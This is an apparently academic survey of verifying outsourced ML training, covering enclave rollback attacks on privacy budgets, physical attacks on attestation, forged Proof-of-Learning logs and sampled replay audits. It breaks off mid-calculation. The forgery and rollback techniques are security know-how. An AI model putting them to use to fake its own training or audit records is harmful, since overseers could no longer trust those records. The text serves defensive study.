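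A running program can detect stale data by comparing it with check values in its protected memory, but it loses those values when it restarts. In *ROLLBACCINE*, Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) call such attacks undetectable because the recovering program cannot distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash. Their example is a program that blocks an account after ten wrong passwords and keeps the count on disk. An attacker who restores an earlier copy of the disk after every few guesses can keep guessing indefinitely.

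### Averaging away the noise

Private training depends on a similar count. *Differential privacy* limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's record. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $R$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in R]$$

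and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. (Practical versions usually add a tiny allowance $\delta$ on the right.) With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including somebody's record can make any outcome at most 1.105 times as likely. Algorithms achieve this by adding random noise to what they compute from the data.

Privacy losses add up across releases, so ten releases at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lose as much privacy as one at $\varepsilon = 1$. The data owner therefore sets a total *privacy budget*, and the program refuses further requests when the budget runs out. If the program stores the remaining budget in a sealed file, the host can restore the budget already used by supplying an older copy of the file.

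Suppose the host uses this to run the same query $n$ times. Each answer is the true value plus fresh, independent noise with standard deviation $s$, and therefore variance $s^2$. The variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,(s^2 + s^2 + \dots + s^2) = \frac{n s^2}{n^2} = \frac{s^2}{n}$$

so its standard deviation is $s/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 100$ that is $s/10$. If 40 patients in a hospital's dataset have some diagnosis and the noise has standard deviation 20, one answer might easily be 25 or 60. The average of a hundred answers will usually lie between 38 and 42.

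The formal guarantee also becomes far weaker. A hundred runs at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can add up to $\varepsilon = 10$, which raises the bound from $e^{0.1}$, the factor of about 1.105 that the data owner agreed to, to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Averaging works best on a number that the program computes the same way each time, such as a count or the noisy gradient of one training step. It would work less well on the final weights of a hundred neural networks, because each later training step depends on the noise in earlier ones, but the host would still have exceeded the privacy budget.

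Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Do Not Forget*, carried out the attack on a real SGX processor, using a thousand census records and a privacy budget of 10. Whenever the budget ran out, their attacker killed the enclave and started a new one with the original budget file. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the relative squared error of the attacker's guesses about income was around 0.25 with one answer per query, and it fell as the attacker repeated each query up to ten times. None of the existing differential-privacy systems they examined protected the budget against this attack.

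### ElephantDP limits what leaves the enclave

ElephantDP defends against rewinding with a *state-continuity module*, a small service outside the host's control that records which saved state is the latest. The enclave computes a noisy answer, subtracts its privacy loss from the privacy budget, and seals the query, the answer and the new budget to disk. It then sends the module a hash of this state and a counter to record. The module accepts only a counter exactly one higher than the last, so if the host runs two copies of the enclave, one can record its update and the other has to stop. The enclave releases the answer only after the module has accepted the update.

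ElephantDP stores the answer so that it can resend the same one if the enclave crashes after the update but before anyone receives the answer. If the new enclave recomputed the answer instead, the noise would be different, and a host could collect as many noisy versions as it wanted by crashing the enclave after every answer. With this protection, queries took between 1.1 and 3.2 times as long, with smaller slowdowns for the more complex queries.

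The proof that ElephantDP preserves privacy assumes that the enclave reveals nothing except the answers it releases. Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues put side channels such as timing out of scope, but warn that a query must run without observable side channels because the host could interrupt it before the budget changes.

### Why timing changes the answer

Kirschte and colleagues built MammothDP for a host that can measure the enclave's timing. It uses S-BDT, a differentially private method, to train boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Its motivating application is the European Health Data Space, whose rules require studies on sensitive records to run in a secure environment and release only anonymised results.

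Their timing experiment used the ordinary version of S-BDT. They trained 500 models on random three-record subsets of a public dataset about abalone, then did the same with one extra record. Each model had 30,000 trees and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. An observer who saw only the running time, and guessed "extra record" whenever it passed 2.64 seconds, correctly identified 29 percent of the runs with the extra record and wrongly flagged 0.2 percent of the others. At the same false-positive rate, an observer who saw only the model could correctly identify at most about $e^{0.1} \times 0.2 \approx 0.22$ percent of the runs with the extra record.

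A dataset of three records is an extreme case, because adding one makes every loop process a third more records. In a dataset of 100,000, one more record would hardly change the running time, and a single measurement would probably reveal nothing. But rewinding lets the host repeat the measurement and average out random variation in timing, just as it can average out privacy noise. If an extra record added one millisecond and the running time varied by 20 milliseconds for unrelated reasons, averaging 10,000 runs would reduce that variation to 0.2 milliseconds.

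ElephantDP permits these reruns. The host requests a computation, times it, and kills the enclave before it saves anything. No answer has come out, the budget hasn't changed, and the module has no record of the run, so the host can repeat this without limit. Kirschte and colleagues therefore update the module before the computation, so that the budget limits what the enclave computes as well as what it releases.

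### A hash chain of inputs

MammothDP adapts an idea from Memoir, a 2011 system. It marks the latest state with the last value of a hash chain over the inputs, so $h_n$ commits to the first $n$ batches of data the enclave received. A training call then runs as follows.

1. The enclave opens its sealed state and compares the chain value there with the one in the module. If they differ, it stops.
2. It seals a copy of the new input, extends the chain, and writes the new value to the module.
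3. Only now does it train, with random numbers derived from a seed that the sealed state contains.
4. It reduces the budget and seals the new state.

If the host kills the enclave during step 3, the disk still holds the state with $h_{n-1}$ while the module holds $h_n$, so a normal start fails. A recovery routine hashes $h_{n-1}$ together with the saved input and continues only if the result is $h_n$. The host cannot substitute a different input, because that would require a collision in the hash function. It can make the enclave repeat the same computation, but each run uses the same seed and adds the same noise, so the host cannot average the noise out.

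The data owners jointly supply the randomness for the seed when the system starts, and the host cannot predict the seed as long as at least one owner is honest. An honest owner also sends its share only once, so the host cannot delete everything and start again with a full budget.

Each recovery still lets the host time the same computation again. The design relies on its code to keep these timings from leaking data. Kirschte and colleagues rewrote S-BDT so that its running time and memory accesses do not depend on the contents of the records. The code loops over every record even when it needs only some, visits every branch of every tree, and avoids processor instructions that take longer for certain numbers. Microwalk, an automated tool, ran 100 random inputs through each component and found no leaks.

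Rewriting the program cannot completely hide the number of records, because more records take longer to process. Padding every dataset to a fixed size doesn't hide it either, because under the standard definition of differential privacy the attacker may choose a dataset twice that size. The data owners instead add a random number of dummy records, so that the running time reveals only a noisy count. For a privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5,000 records, which is tolerable for a dataset of 120,000 records but too large for one of 1,300.

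MammothDP seems to have a gap in its protection against forks. Its module only needs to read and write, whereas ElephantDP's must also compare counters. Taken literally, MammothDP's procedure would let two copies both pass the check in step 1 before either writes in step 2, and then train on different inputs from the same budget. The published security argument covers old files and tampering with the module, but does not discuss copies that run simultaneously. Locking the module during the first two steps, or using ElephantDP's rule about counters, would solve this.

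### What the module must do, and what it costs

The defence now depends on a few bytes stored in a separate module. The module has to keep the latest value through crashes and power cuts, prevent anyone but the enclave from replacing it unnoticed, and return the current value instead of a replayed one. MammothDP uses a TPM, a standard security chip, with a password that only the enclave holds. To block replays, the enclave sends a fresh random number and the chip includes it in its signed reply. The host can still overwrite the chip's contents under its own password, but then the enclave will not run, so the host only disrupts the service, which it can always do by switching off the machine.

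A chip inside the host's own server is awkward to rely on. Brandenburger and colleagues object that hardware counters in general are slow and tie a job to one machine, when cloud companies routinely move jobs between machines. A crash at the wrong moment can also make an honest host look as if it cheated, although MammothDP's recovery routine deals with that.

Several machines can share the task instead. *ROTE*, a system for SGX, has enclaves on different machines confirm each other's latest state, so an attacker must reset all of them to succeed. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, uses a replicated, append-only ledger. ElephantDP's module also consisted of enclaves, three in all, so an attack that broke enclaves in general would compromise the module too.

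The added running time varies widely. ElephantDP's three-machine module took 1.4 milliseconds per update, and seven machines took 3.1. MammothDP's exchange with the TPM took about five seconds per training call, mostly for authentication. That delay is negligible for a job that trains once and releases one model. A fine-tuning run that repeated the exchange before each of 1,000 steps would spend 83 minutes waiting for the TPM, compared with a second or two for ElephantDP's three-machine module. The timing protection adds more overhead than either, since the rewritten code took between 1.6 and 69 times as long as ordinary S-BDT.

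These systems prevent an enclave from continuing on stale data, but they don't restore lost data. Chu and colleagues copy disk writes to other machines so that a program can recover after a rollback and continue. Their system runs unmodified software and slowed most benchmarks by no more than 19 percent. It wouldn't stop a host from timing a computation and killing it before the first write.

### Attacks that the threat models leave out

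All of this assumes that the enclave is secure. Wilde and colleagues exclude side channels and denial of service from their analysis, and Chu and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks. MammothDP allows for timing attacks but assumes that the host cannot read the enclave's memory directly, interfere with its execution or forge an attestation.

A cloud company normally owns the hardware and also operates the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. Oddly, the usual threat model described in the primer on SEV-SNP assumes that this company might attack through the hypervisor but can be trusted to keep the hardware secure. The model doesn't cover attacks by anyone who can attach equipment to a running server.

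Two attacks published in autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used a device placed between a server's memory and the rest of the machine. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost at about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM. Both worked on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to current Intel and AMD servers, again for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000.

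The damage to attestation is worse than the theft of one customer's data. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a server with all its security updates installed. The key let them sign valid reports for programs that ran outside any enclave. They also passed the attestation for NVIDIA's protected GPUs while running the work unprotected. A provider who did this could run one epoch outside an enclave, copy the client's data, and present a valid attestation for a program that runs three epochs.

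Intel (2025) wrote that these attacks fall outside the protection its server memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It added that an optional integrity mode on some newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's announcement about the later attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept the same position. AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that relies on enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a real fix needs new hardware because the weakness lies in how the processor encrypts memory.

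The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against" (Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Intel's documents support its narrower claim that physical access is outside the enclaves' stated threat model. But many customers bought enclaves so that they would not have to trust the operator, and Chuang and colleagues found systems that accepted any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of its location.

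An ordinary attestation does not show where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes to pair each attestation with a statement, signed by the cloud provider, that the machine is in the provider's data centre. In TEE Anchor, an organisation similarly endorses the machines it controls. Either scheme would expose someone who runs a server at home and claims it is in a guarded building, but would not help a client who distrusts the cloud company itself.

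*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD processors, so physical security isn't enough to protect those processors.

The risk from the physical attacks depends on the host. At a large cloud company, an employee would have to get the device past guards and cameras, attach it to the right server and retrieve it later, probably with help from colleagues who might reveal the attack. A company with a reputation to lose also has good reason not to order such an attack just to skip a few epochs. The owner of a dozen rented-out GPU servers in a private warehouse could do it alone, so a valid attestation from that warehouse is weak evidence of what ran there.

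## Proof-of-Learning and fabricated training logs

A client who does not trust the host's hardware can ask for a log of the training and replay parts of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol. Other researchers soon broke it, and several groups have since tried to repair it.

Jia and colleagues had two uses in mind for the training log. A company whose model leaked could show its log to a court, while the thief would have only the finished weights. A company that spread its training over many hired machines could use logs to check that each machine did its share. For either use, producing a convincing log must be at least as hard as doing the training. Jia and colleagues support their case for security with experiments and arguments about how training behaves, rather than with cryptographic proofs of each step, which are too slow for large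 neural networks.

### What the trainer records and the auditor replays

The trainer saves the weights after every $k$ steps. For each step, it also records which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings, such as the learning rate. It encrypts the log so that only the auditor can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that a thief cannot copy the log and claim to have had it first. A trainer with private data can publish only the hashes, as a commitment to the data, and hand over batches when the auditor asks for them.

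The auditor first checks the starting weights. Training from scratch usually starts from random weights drawn from a known distribution, and the auditor can use a statistical test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) to check whether the recorded weights fit it. The test can detect even a small amount of training. In one experiment, an image classifier's weights failed it after seven training steps on average, when the classifier was still barely better than guessing. A trainer who starts from an existing model must also supply that model's log.

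Next, the auditor measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next, picks the $Q$ largest jumps in each epoch, and replays those. It loads the checkpoint $W_t$, runs $k$ steps on the recorded batches to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts if

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $W_{t+k}$ is the recorded checkpoint, $d$ is a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

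The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay, but much smaller than the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Jia and colleagues express the tolerance as a fraction of this second distance. If independent models are 70 apart, a tolerance of 0.1 accepts a replay up to 7 away from the record.

Tests of the Proof-of-Learning protocol used two image classifiers: ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run from the same start with the same batches gave an error of 0.955. Rounding differences had accumulated until the replayed model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated one, so the auditor has to replay short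 stretches instead.

Short stretches require many checkpoints. With $k = 1$ and $Q = 1$, the auditor repeats only 200 of the 78,000 steps, but the trainer has to save the weights 78,000 times. With one checkpoint per epoch, which many trainers save anyway, each epoch has only one interval, so even $Q = 1$ means repeating the entire run. A checkpoint of a seven-billion-parameter language model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving one after each of 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take about 14 terabytes.

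### What the forger has, and four ways to forge

The threat model assumes an honest auditor and a forger who has obtained the final weights. The forger also has the training data, which they may alter, and knows the architecture, optimizer and settings. They do not know the trainer's random choices, such as the starting weights and batch order.

Jia and colleagues call a forged log a spoof and define four kinds.

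- In *retraining-based* spoofing, the forger reproduces the trainer's own log exactly.
- In *stochastic* spoofing, the forger makes a different log that ends in the same weights and is valid at every step.
- In *structurally correct* spoofing, the log has the right format but contains at least one step that training would not have produced, and the auditor accepts it anyway.
- In *distillation-based* spoofing, the forger makes a valid log for a modified model that performs about as well as the stolen one.

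A forger who spends as much as the original trainer gains nothing by the protocol's standards, so Jia and colleagues count a spoof as dishonest only if it is cheaper than training. Their security requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{trainer}}] \le \mathbb{E}[C_{\text{forger}}]$$

where each $C$ is a cost in computation and storage, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over random choices, and the forger may use any strategy other than honest training.

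To support this, Jia and colleagues looked at forgers who work backwards from the stolen weights. Undoing a step means finding weights $W_{t-1}$ from which one training step leads to $W_t$. Even checking a candidate for $W_{t-1}$ takes one gradient computation, so undoing a step takes at least as much computation as performing it. The forger could try to save work by undoing fewer, larger steps, but this made errors grow quickly in tests on a small digit classifier. On the CIFAR models, the starting weights they reached by going backwards also failed the statistical test. They had no general proof, so they conjectured that inverting a run by numerical root-finding takes at least as much computation as training. The conjecture covers only one of the forgery methods to which the requirement applies.

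They also tried joining two genuine logs. The forger trains a fresh model for a few steps, which gives a valid beginning, then fine-tunes the stolen model for one epoch, which gives a valid end. The only false step is the jump between them. An auditor who replayed 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But the jump is far larger than any real training step, so an auditor who replays the largest update in every epoch is certain to find it. This is the main argument for checking the largest updates.

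### Training data that teaches the model nothing

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the forger's permission to alter the data. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to misclassify it. Zhang and colleagues made similar changes to training images to make invented checkpoints look connected.

The forger draws starting weights from the correct distribution and rearranges them so that the largest value sits where the stolen model has its largest weight, and so on down. The statistical test ignores the positions of the values, so the rearranged weights still pass despite being closer to the stolen model. The forger then places checkpoints at equal distances between the start and the stolen model, each within the tolerance of the next. Finally, it alters the images in each batch until the model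 has almost nothing left to learn from them. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and almost eliminated the gradient.

When the auditor replays an interval, the weights barely move. The replay never reaches the next checkpoint, but the auditor accepts the interval because that checkpoint is already within the tolerance. The changes to the images are invisible to the eye.

Each forged step takes about 31 gradient computations, compared with one for an honest step. The forgery still takes less computation than honest training if it has fewer than 78,000 / 31, or about 2,516, steps. A faster version alters all the batches in an interval together. The table lists the forgery lengths at which this version, with checkpoints every 100 steps, produced smaller replay errors than an honest log and took less time than honest training.

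| Model and data | Steps in the honest log | Steps in a successful forgery |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 to 18,000 |

If forging time grows in proportion to the length of the log, the shortest successful forgeries took roughly 17, 38 and 3 percent of the honest training time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot catch the forger by demanding a minimum number of steps. That conclusion seems right for ImageNet, where a forgery that takes less time than honest training can be nearly as long as the honest log. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where the honest log is 13 times as long as the longest such forgery.

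An auditor who knows the original dataset can defeat the attack by comparing the images with the originals. In an ownership dispute, the auditor may only be able to check whether one claimant's data is a doctored copy of the other's. To test this case, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves, trained the honest model on one and forged the log with the other, and the attack still worked. A client who supplies the data for a fine-tuning job can detect the attack much more easily, because the altered batches will not match the client's own copy.

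### Tiny steps and decoy steps

All seven designers of Proof-of-Learning then joined Congyu Fang to study its weaknesses. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) agree that the protocol is insecure, but object that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weak version of it. On CIFAR-100, the attack used $k = 100$ and a tolerance of 0.1, and it stopped working when Fang and colleagues reduced both by a factor of ten. The auditor sets these values, so it could have chosen smaller ones.

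The two teams also classify the attack differently. Zhang and colleagues call it stochastic spoofing, which would mean every step is valid. Fang and colleagues call it structurally correct spoofing, which fits better because training on the altered images would never have taken the model from one checkpoint to the next.

Fang and colleagues found a way to exploit the tolerance that takes much less computation, the *infinitesimal update attack*. The forger again places checkpoints on a line from random starting weights to the stolen model, but writes an extremely small learning rate into the log instead of altering images. A replay with that learning rate hardly changes the weights, whatever the data, and the result is within the tolerance of the next recorded checkpoint. Suppose the tolerance is 0.008, the recorded jump is 0.001 and the replayed jump is 0.00001. The record and the replay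 differ by at most 0.00101, so the auditor accepts, although the recorded jump is a hundred times as large as the replayed one.

They tested this on the same two ResNet models, with a tolerance of 0.008 and an auditor who replayed every update. The errors stayed well below the tolerance. The forger trains nothing and does about one arithmetic operation per weight for each checkpoint. Fang and colleagues count this as at most one forward pass (one run of the model on its input), and $k$ steps of honest training as about $3k$ forward passes. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the forgery takes at most a thirtieth of the computation of honest training.

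Their second attack, *blindfold top-Q*, exploits the auditor's practice of replaying the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch. The forger performs $Q$ genuine updates per epoch with a large learning rate and fills in the rest with smaller, interpolated updates. The auditor therefore replays only the genuine updates and finds nothing wrong. With $Q = 5$, the auditor never selected a false update. If the trainer saves a checkpoint after every step, the forger does 5 of the 390 training steps in each epoch, or 1.3 percent of the work.

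The original paper by Jia and colleagues warns that a forger who knows $Q$ could plant $Q$ large, legitimate updates. It suggests replaying more updates, also replaying some chosen at random, or testing the checkpoints' accuracy. Fang and colleagues later built a working version of the attack.

The attack requires the forger to know $Q$ and the selection rule, which is a reasonable assumption. Jia and colleagues themselves suggest that the law might fix $Q$ and $\delta$, in which case anyone could look them up. (Fang and colleagues criticise Zhang and colleagues for letting the forger know the tolerance, but their own threat model does the same.)

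Any selection rule that the forger can predict has this problem, because the forger can do honest work exactly where the auditor will look. Random selection would almost certainly miss the single false step in the glued log. In a blindfold log, however, 385 of the 390 steps in each epoch are false, so even one random replay per epoch would probably hit one, though the auditor would still need a tolerance tight enough to reject it. An auditor can use both rules, replaying the largest jumps and some steps drawn at random after the trainer has sealed the log, as Xia and colleagues require for their random challenges.

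### What a formal guarantee would need

Both attacks are structurally correct spoofs, and an auditor could block them with better checks. Fang and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody can currently prove any version of this protocol secure, because a proof would need three results that learning theory lacks.

The first problem is noise. Fang and colleagues prove that each training step has a smallest tolerance that lets a chosen share of honest replays pass. But finding it requires knowing how the noise is distributed at that step, which depends on the weights, the chip and the software. A looser tolerance could let forged steps pass. This problem disappears if the auditor can reproduce the trainer's results bit for bit, as Xia and colleagues did on matching hardware, but Proof-of-Learning was designed to work across different machines.

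The second concerns partial checking. To replay only some updates and still be sure of the rest, the auditor needs a *representative subset*, one that includes a false update whenever the log contains any. To choose one, the auditor must know which updates the final model depends on, or which could not have occurred if earlier ones were wrong. An update's size alone is a poor guide, and optimizer researchers have worked on similar questions for years without settling them.

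The third question, still open, is whether stochastic spoofing can take less compute than honest training. A forger knows the final weights, which the trainer did not know at the start, and might use them to find a valid route there with less work. For simple models whose loss has a single lowest point, anyone who trains to the end arrives at the same weights, but neural networks have a huge number of low points. When Fang and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly with different random choices, the resulting models were about as far from each other as from zero.

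Fang and colleagues looked for a way to do stochastic spoofing with little computation and did not find one. Reordering the data didn't help, because at the stages of training they examined, no single training example moved the forger's model closer to the stolen one. When they generated artificial data to pull the model towards the stolen one, moving closer conflicted with learning the data. A modified optimizer steadily reduced the distance, but it was still large after 200 epochs, the full length of honest training. These failures are decent evidence that no known method of stochastic spoofing takes little computation. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, they don't rule out a method discovered later.

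### Repairs

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If $g$ is the recorded change in the weights and $g'$ the replayed change, the auditor accepts only if

$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \min(\|g\|, \|g'\|)$$

where the double bars denote length and $\alpha$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 1$, the difference must be shorter than both changes, so the two must point within 60 degrees of each other. In the example above, the replayed jump of 0.00001 now limits the permitted difference to 0.00001, and the auditor rejects the recorded jump of 0.001. In tests this rule rejected both the infinitesimal update attack and Zhang and colleagues' attack, and it still accepted honest models trained with a learning rate a hundred times smaller than usual. But it only applies to updates that the auditor replays, so it does not by itself stop the blindfold attack.

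*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) drops replay on the original data. It assumes a stronger forger, who knows the trainer's random seed and submits the training code as an executable program that the auditor cannot easily inspect. The program can hide a term that pulls the weights towards the stolen model. Jia and colleagues had dismissed this attack because the stolen weights would be visible in the training rule.

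Chang and colleagues' auditor uses the checkpoints and the training program to generate artificial images on which the program would produce a similar series of checkpoints. It then trains new models on these images and measures their accuracy on real test data. Checkpoints from genuine training should contain information about the real data that invented checkpoints largely lack. If several people claim the same model, the auditor awards it to the one whose artificial images produce the most accurate new models.

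The experiments compared an honest log with seven forged ones for each of three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest log always led to higher accuracy than the forgeries, but the margin was sometimes narrow. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best forgery. The hidden-pull attack was usually the strongest forgery. With only 100 artificial images and a small network, the best forgery led to almost twice the accuracy of the honest log, so the auditor would have attributed the model to the thief.

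The method picks the best of several claimants, so it identifies the real trainer only if the real trainer takes part. If the only claimants are two thieves, it picks one of them. A client with one provider has no other claimant to compare it with. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no strict proof of security for their implementation and have not tested it on large language models.

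Another approach is to mark the weights during training. *PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the run into segments and embeds a watermark in each one, a hidden pattern in the weights derived from a hash of the previous segment's weights. The auditor checks the chain of watermarks without seeing the data, using 1.5 to 10 percent of the computing that replay usually takes. In two attacks that Deng and colleagues devised themselves, forging a chain took between 1.1 and 4 times as much computing as making an honest one. At 1.1, a slightly better attack could make forging take less computing than honest training. A client also learns little from the watermarks about whether the provider used the agreed data.

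*PoTS* (2025) moves the check into training so that the auditor can catch a backdoor early. It sets the tolerance from the spread of the auditor's own randomised runs. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a training record that an auditor can check in a single pass, with much less work than repeating the run, but it supports this efficiency claim with experiments instead of a proof.

### Which aims survive

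The best-supported claim of Proof-of-Learning is completeness, meaning that an honest trainer should pass if the auditor replays the log in short stretches with a well-chosen tolerance. The claim that forging a log takes as much effort as training has been refuted, because anyone with the final weights can produce a log that passes the original checks using a small fraction of the computation needed for training.

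A training log can still support a claim of ownership, but the claim is weaker and depends mostly on the timestamp. If the company published its signed log before the model leaked, a thief who forges a log cannot backdate it. A timestamped hash of the final weights would provide much of the same evidence without any log. Neither helps against a thief who trains a new model to imitate the stolen one, since the new model has different weights and a genuine log. Jia and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their protocol cannot link a model to such an imitation.

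Replay is still useful to a client who orders training, if the client fixes more in advance than Proof-of-Learning did. A client who has specified the learning rate will notice a tiny one in the log, and a client who has supplied the data will notice altered images. These precautions would not necessarily stop a blindfold attack. A straight line is the shortest route between two models, so interpolated steps can easily be smaller than steps from real training, even at the agreed learning rate, and an auditor who replays only the largest steps would miss them.

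### The trouble with defining cheating by cost

The requirement that forging take at least as much computation as training applies to every possible forger, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet, but experiments can only test known methods. Jia and colleagues showed that several obvious methods required a lot of computation, and within months Zhang and colleagues found one that required less.

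Comparing computation per step is also misleading. Jia and colleagues argued that undoing a step takes at least as much computation as performing it, and Chang and colleagues similarly assume that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update. Zhang and colleagues' attack is consistent with both. It uses 31 times as much computation per step but less in total, because it needs far fewer steps. Chang and colleagues also have to assume that no forger knows a more efficient way to train the model than its owner does, on the grounds that the owner would have used it.

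Even a correct bound on the computation required would not cover everything a client cares about. An employee who trains a backdoor into the model may do all the required work and more, so a test of effort would not detect the backdoor. The test would also wrongly flag a provider who honestly gets the same weights by a faster method.

A client can avoid these problems by checking the chain of states instead of the amount of computation used to produce it. If the client has fixed every input in advance, including the random seed, and the arithmetic is reproducible, only one chain is correct, and a log with any other chain is false.

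## Auditors who replay a sample of steps

An auditor can check a training log by rerunning the whole job if the client has fixed every input and the arithmetic is reproducible. But this takes as much computing as the original training, and a client with the hardware for it would hardly need a provider. Three systems from 2026 instead have the auditor replay a random sample of the training steps.

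These schemes differ mainly in what the auditor may see. In ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, the client or a delegate opens the checkpoints and batches. In AFTUNE, by Jin and colleagues, the client never sees the weights, because the provider sells access to a proprietary model. *SciCheck* is for scientists who check each other's experiments, and its auditor is a colleague who also trains a model for comparison.

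An audit of this kind has four stages.

1. *Commit.* Both sides fix the base model, data and settings. As training runs, the trainer saves checkpoints and hashes a record of each step or group of steps.
2. *Seal.* The trainer hands over a hash that covers all the records, and somebody else notes the time.
3. *Draw.* Random numbers select some of the steps.
4. *Replay.* The trainer opens the checkpoints and batches for those steps, and the auditor reruns them and compares the results with the records.

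### Why the draw must follow the seal

The seal has to come before the draw, because a trainer who knew in advance which steps would be replayed could train honestly on only those steps, as in the blindfold attack.

The draw can be computed from the seal itself, for example by treating the digits of the hash as step numbers. This needs no outside source of randomness, but a cheater can defeat it, as Lim and Yong (2026) explain in *Seal, Then Sample*. They study a service that runs a language model and proves a sample of the computation. The service can fake part of the work, seal it and look at the resulting draw. If the draw includes a fake, the service changes something and seals again. On GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

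A trainer could probably reseal a training log even faster, since changing the salt in the last record is enough to change the final hash. If a tenth of the steps are fake and the auditor replays 29, a draw misses every fake about 5 percent of the time, so the trainer would need only about twenty attempts on average to find a seal that passes.

The draw needs a random value that the trainer cannot know while sealing. The auditor can choose one afterwards, as in Xia and colleagues' main tests. This is enough for the auditor, but an outsider cannot check that the auditor chose the value at random and didn't tell the trainer beforehand.

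A public randomness beacon removes this doubt. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand, a network of independent operators that jointly publishes a random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict or choose a value unless enough operators collude, and anyone can check past values. In the full ReplayAudit protocol, the auditor acknowledges the seal, takes the next drand value and hashes it together with the seal to select the steps. *OVIG* also mixes the seal with later randomness.

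Even with a beacon, a trainer can prepare several seals and show only the one with the most favorable sample. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for an audit that reveals a tenth of 1,000 items, ten of them bad. A trainer who prepares one seal escapes detection with probability 0.35. If the trainer secretly prepares five, the chance that at least one escapes is 0.88. They propose agreeing on a name for the audit in advance and having several independent servers each accept only one seal under that name. This requires at least one of the servers to be honest.

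A cheating trainer might also register a seal, see that the draw would expose it, claim that a server failed to respond and start again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the person relying on the audit ask the servers directly what they registered. A client who has ordered one training job can use a simpler rule. The trainer gets one seal for the job and fails the audit if it won't open the selected steps.

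### Logs rewritten before the seal

If the log is sealed only at the end of the run, the trainer can edit it before then and compute the hashes from the edited version. The hashes will all agree, so an auditor could detect a swapped batch like the employee's only by replaying the edited step.

Xia and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting on an honest run of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made three versions, altering an earlier loss, the optimizer's running averages or the position in the data, and resealed the log each time so that the hashes were consistent. The auditor's checks rejected all three.

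AFTUNE leaves less time for editing because the provider sends the client hashes during training. The client also hashes the dataset before handing it over.

### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose a run has $N$ steps, $k$ of them would fail a replay, and the auditor replays $s$ different steps chosen at random. There are $\binom{N}{s}$ equally likely selections. Of these, $\binom{N-k}{s}$ consist entirely of good steps, so the probability of drawing at least one bad step is

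$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

For $k = 1$ this reduces to $s/N$. For $k = 5$, $N = 200$ and $s = 10$, cancelling the common factors gives

$$P = 1 - \frac{190 \times 189 \times 188 \times 187 \times 186}{200 \times 199 \times 198 \times 197 \times 196} = 0.2283$$

The same formula gives the other chances for ten draws from a 200-step run.

| Bad steps among 200 | Chance that ten draws include one |
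|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% |
| 5 | 22.83% |
| 10 | 40.85% |
| 20 | 66.0% |

To see how many draws an auditor needs, let $f$ be the share of the run that is fake. Each draw misses the fakes with probability at most $1-f$, so the whole audit misses them with probability at most $(1-f)^s$. If a tenth of the run is fake and the auditor wants 95 percent detection, then

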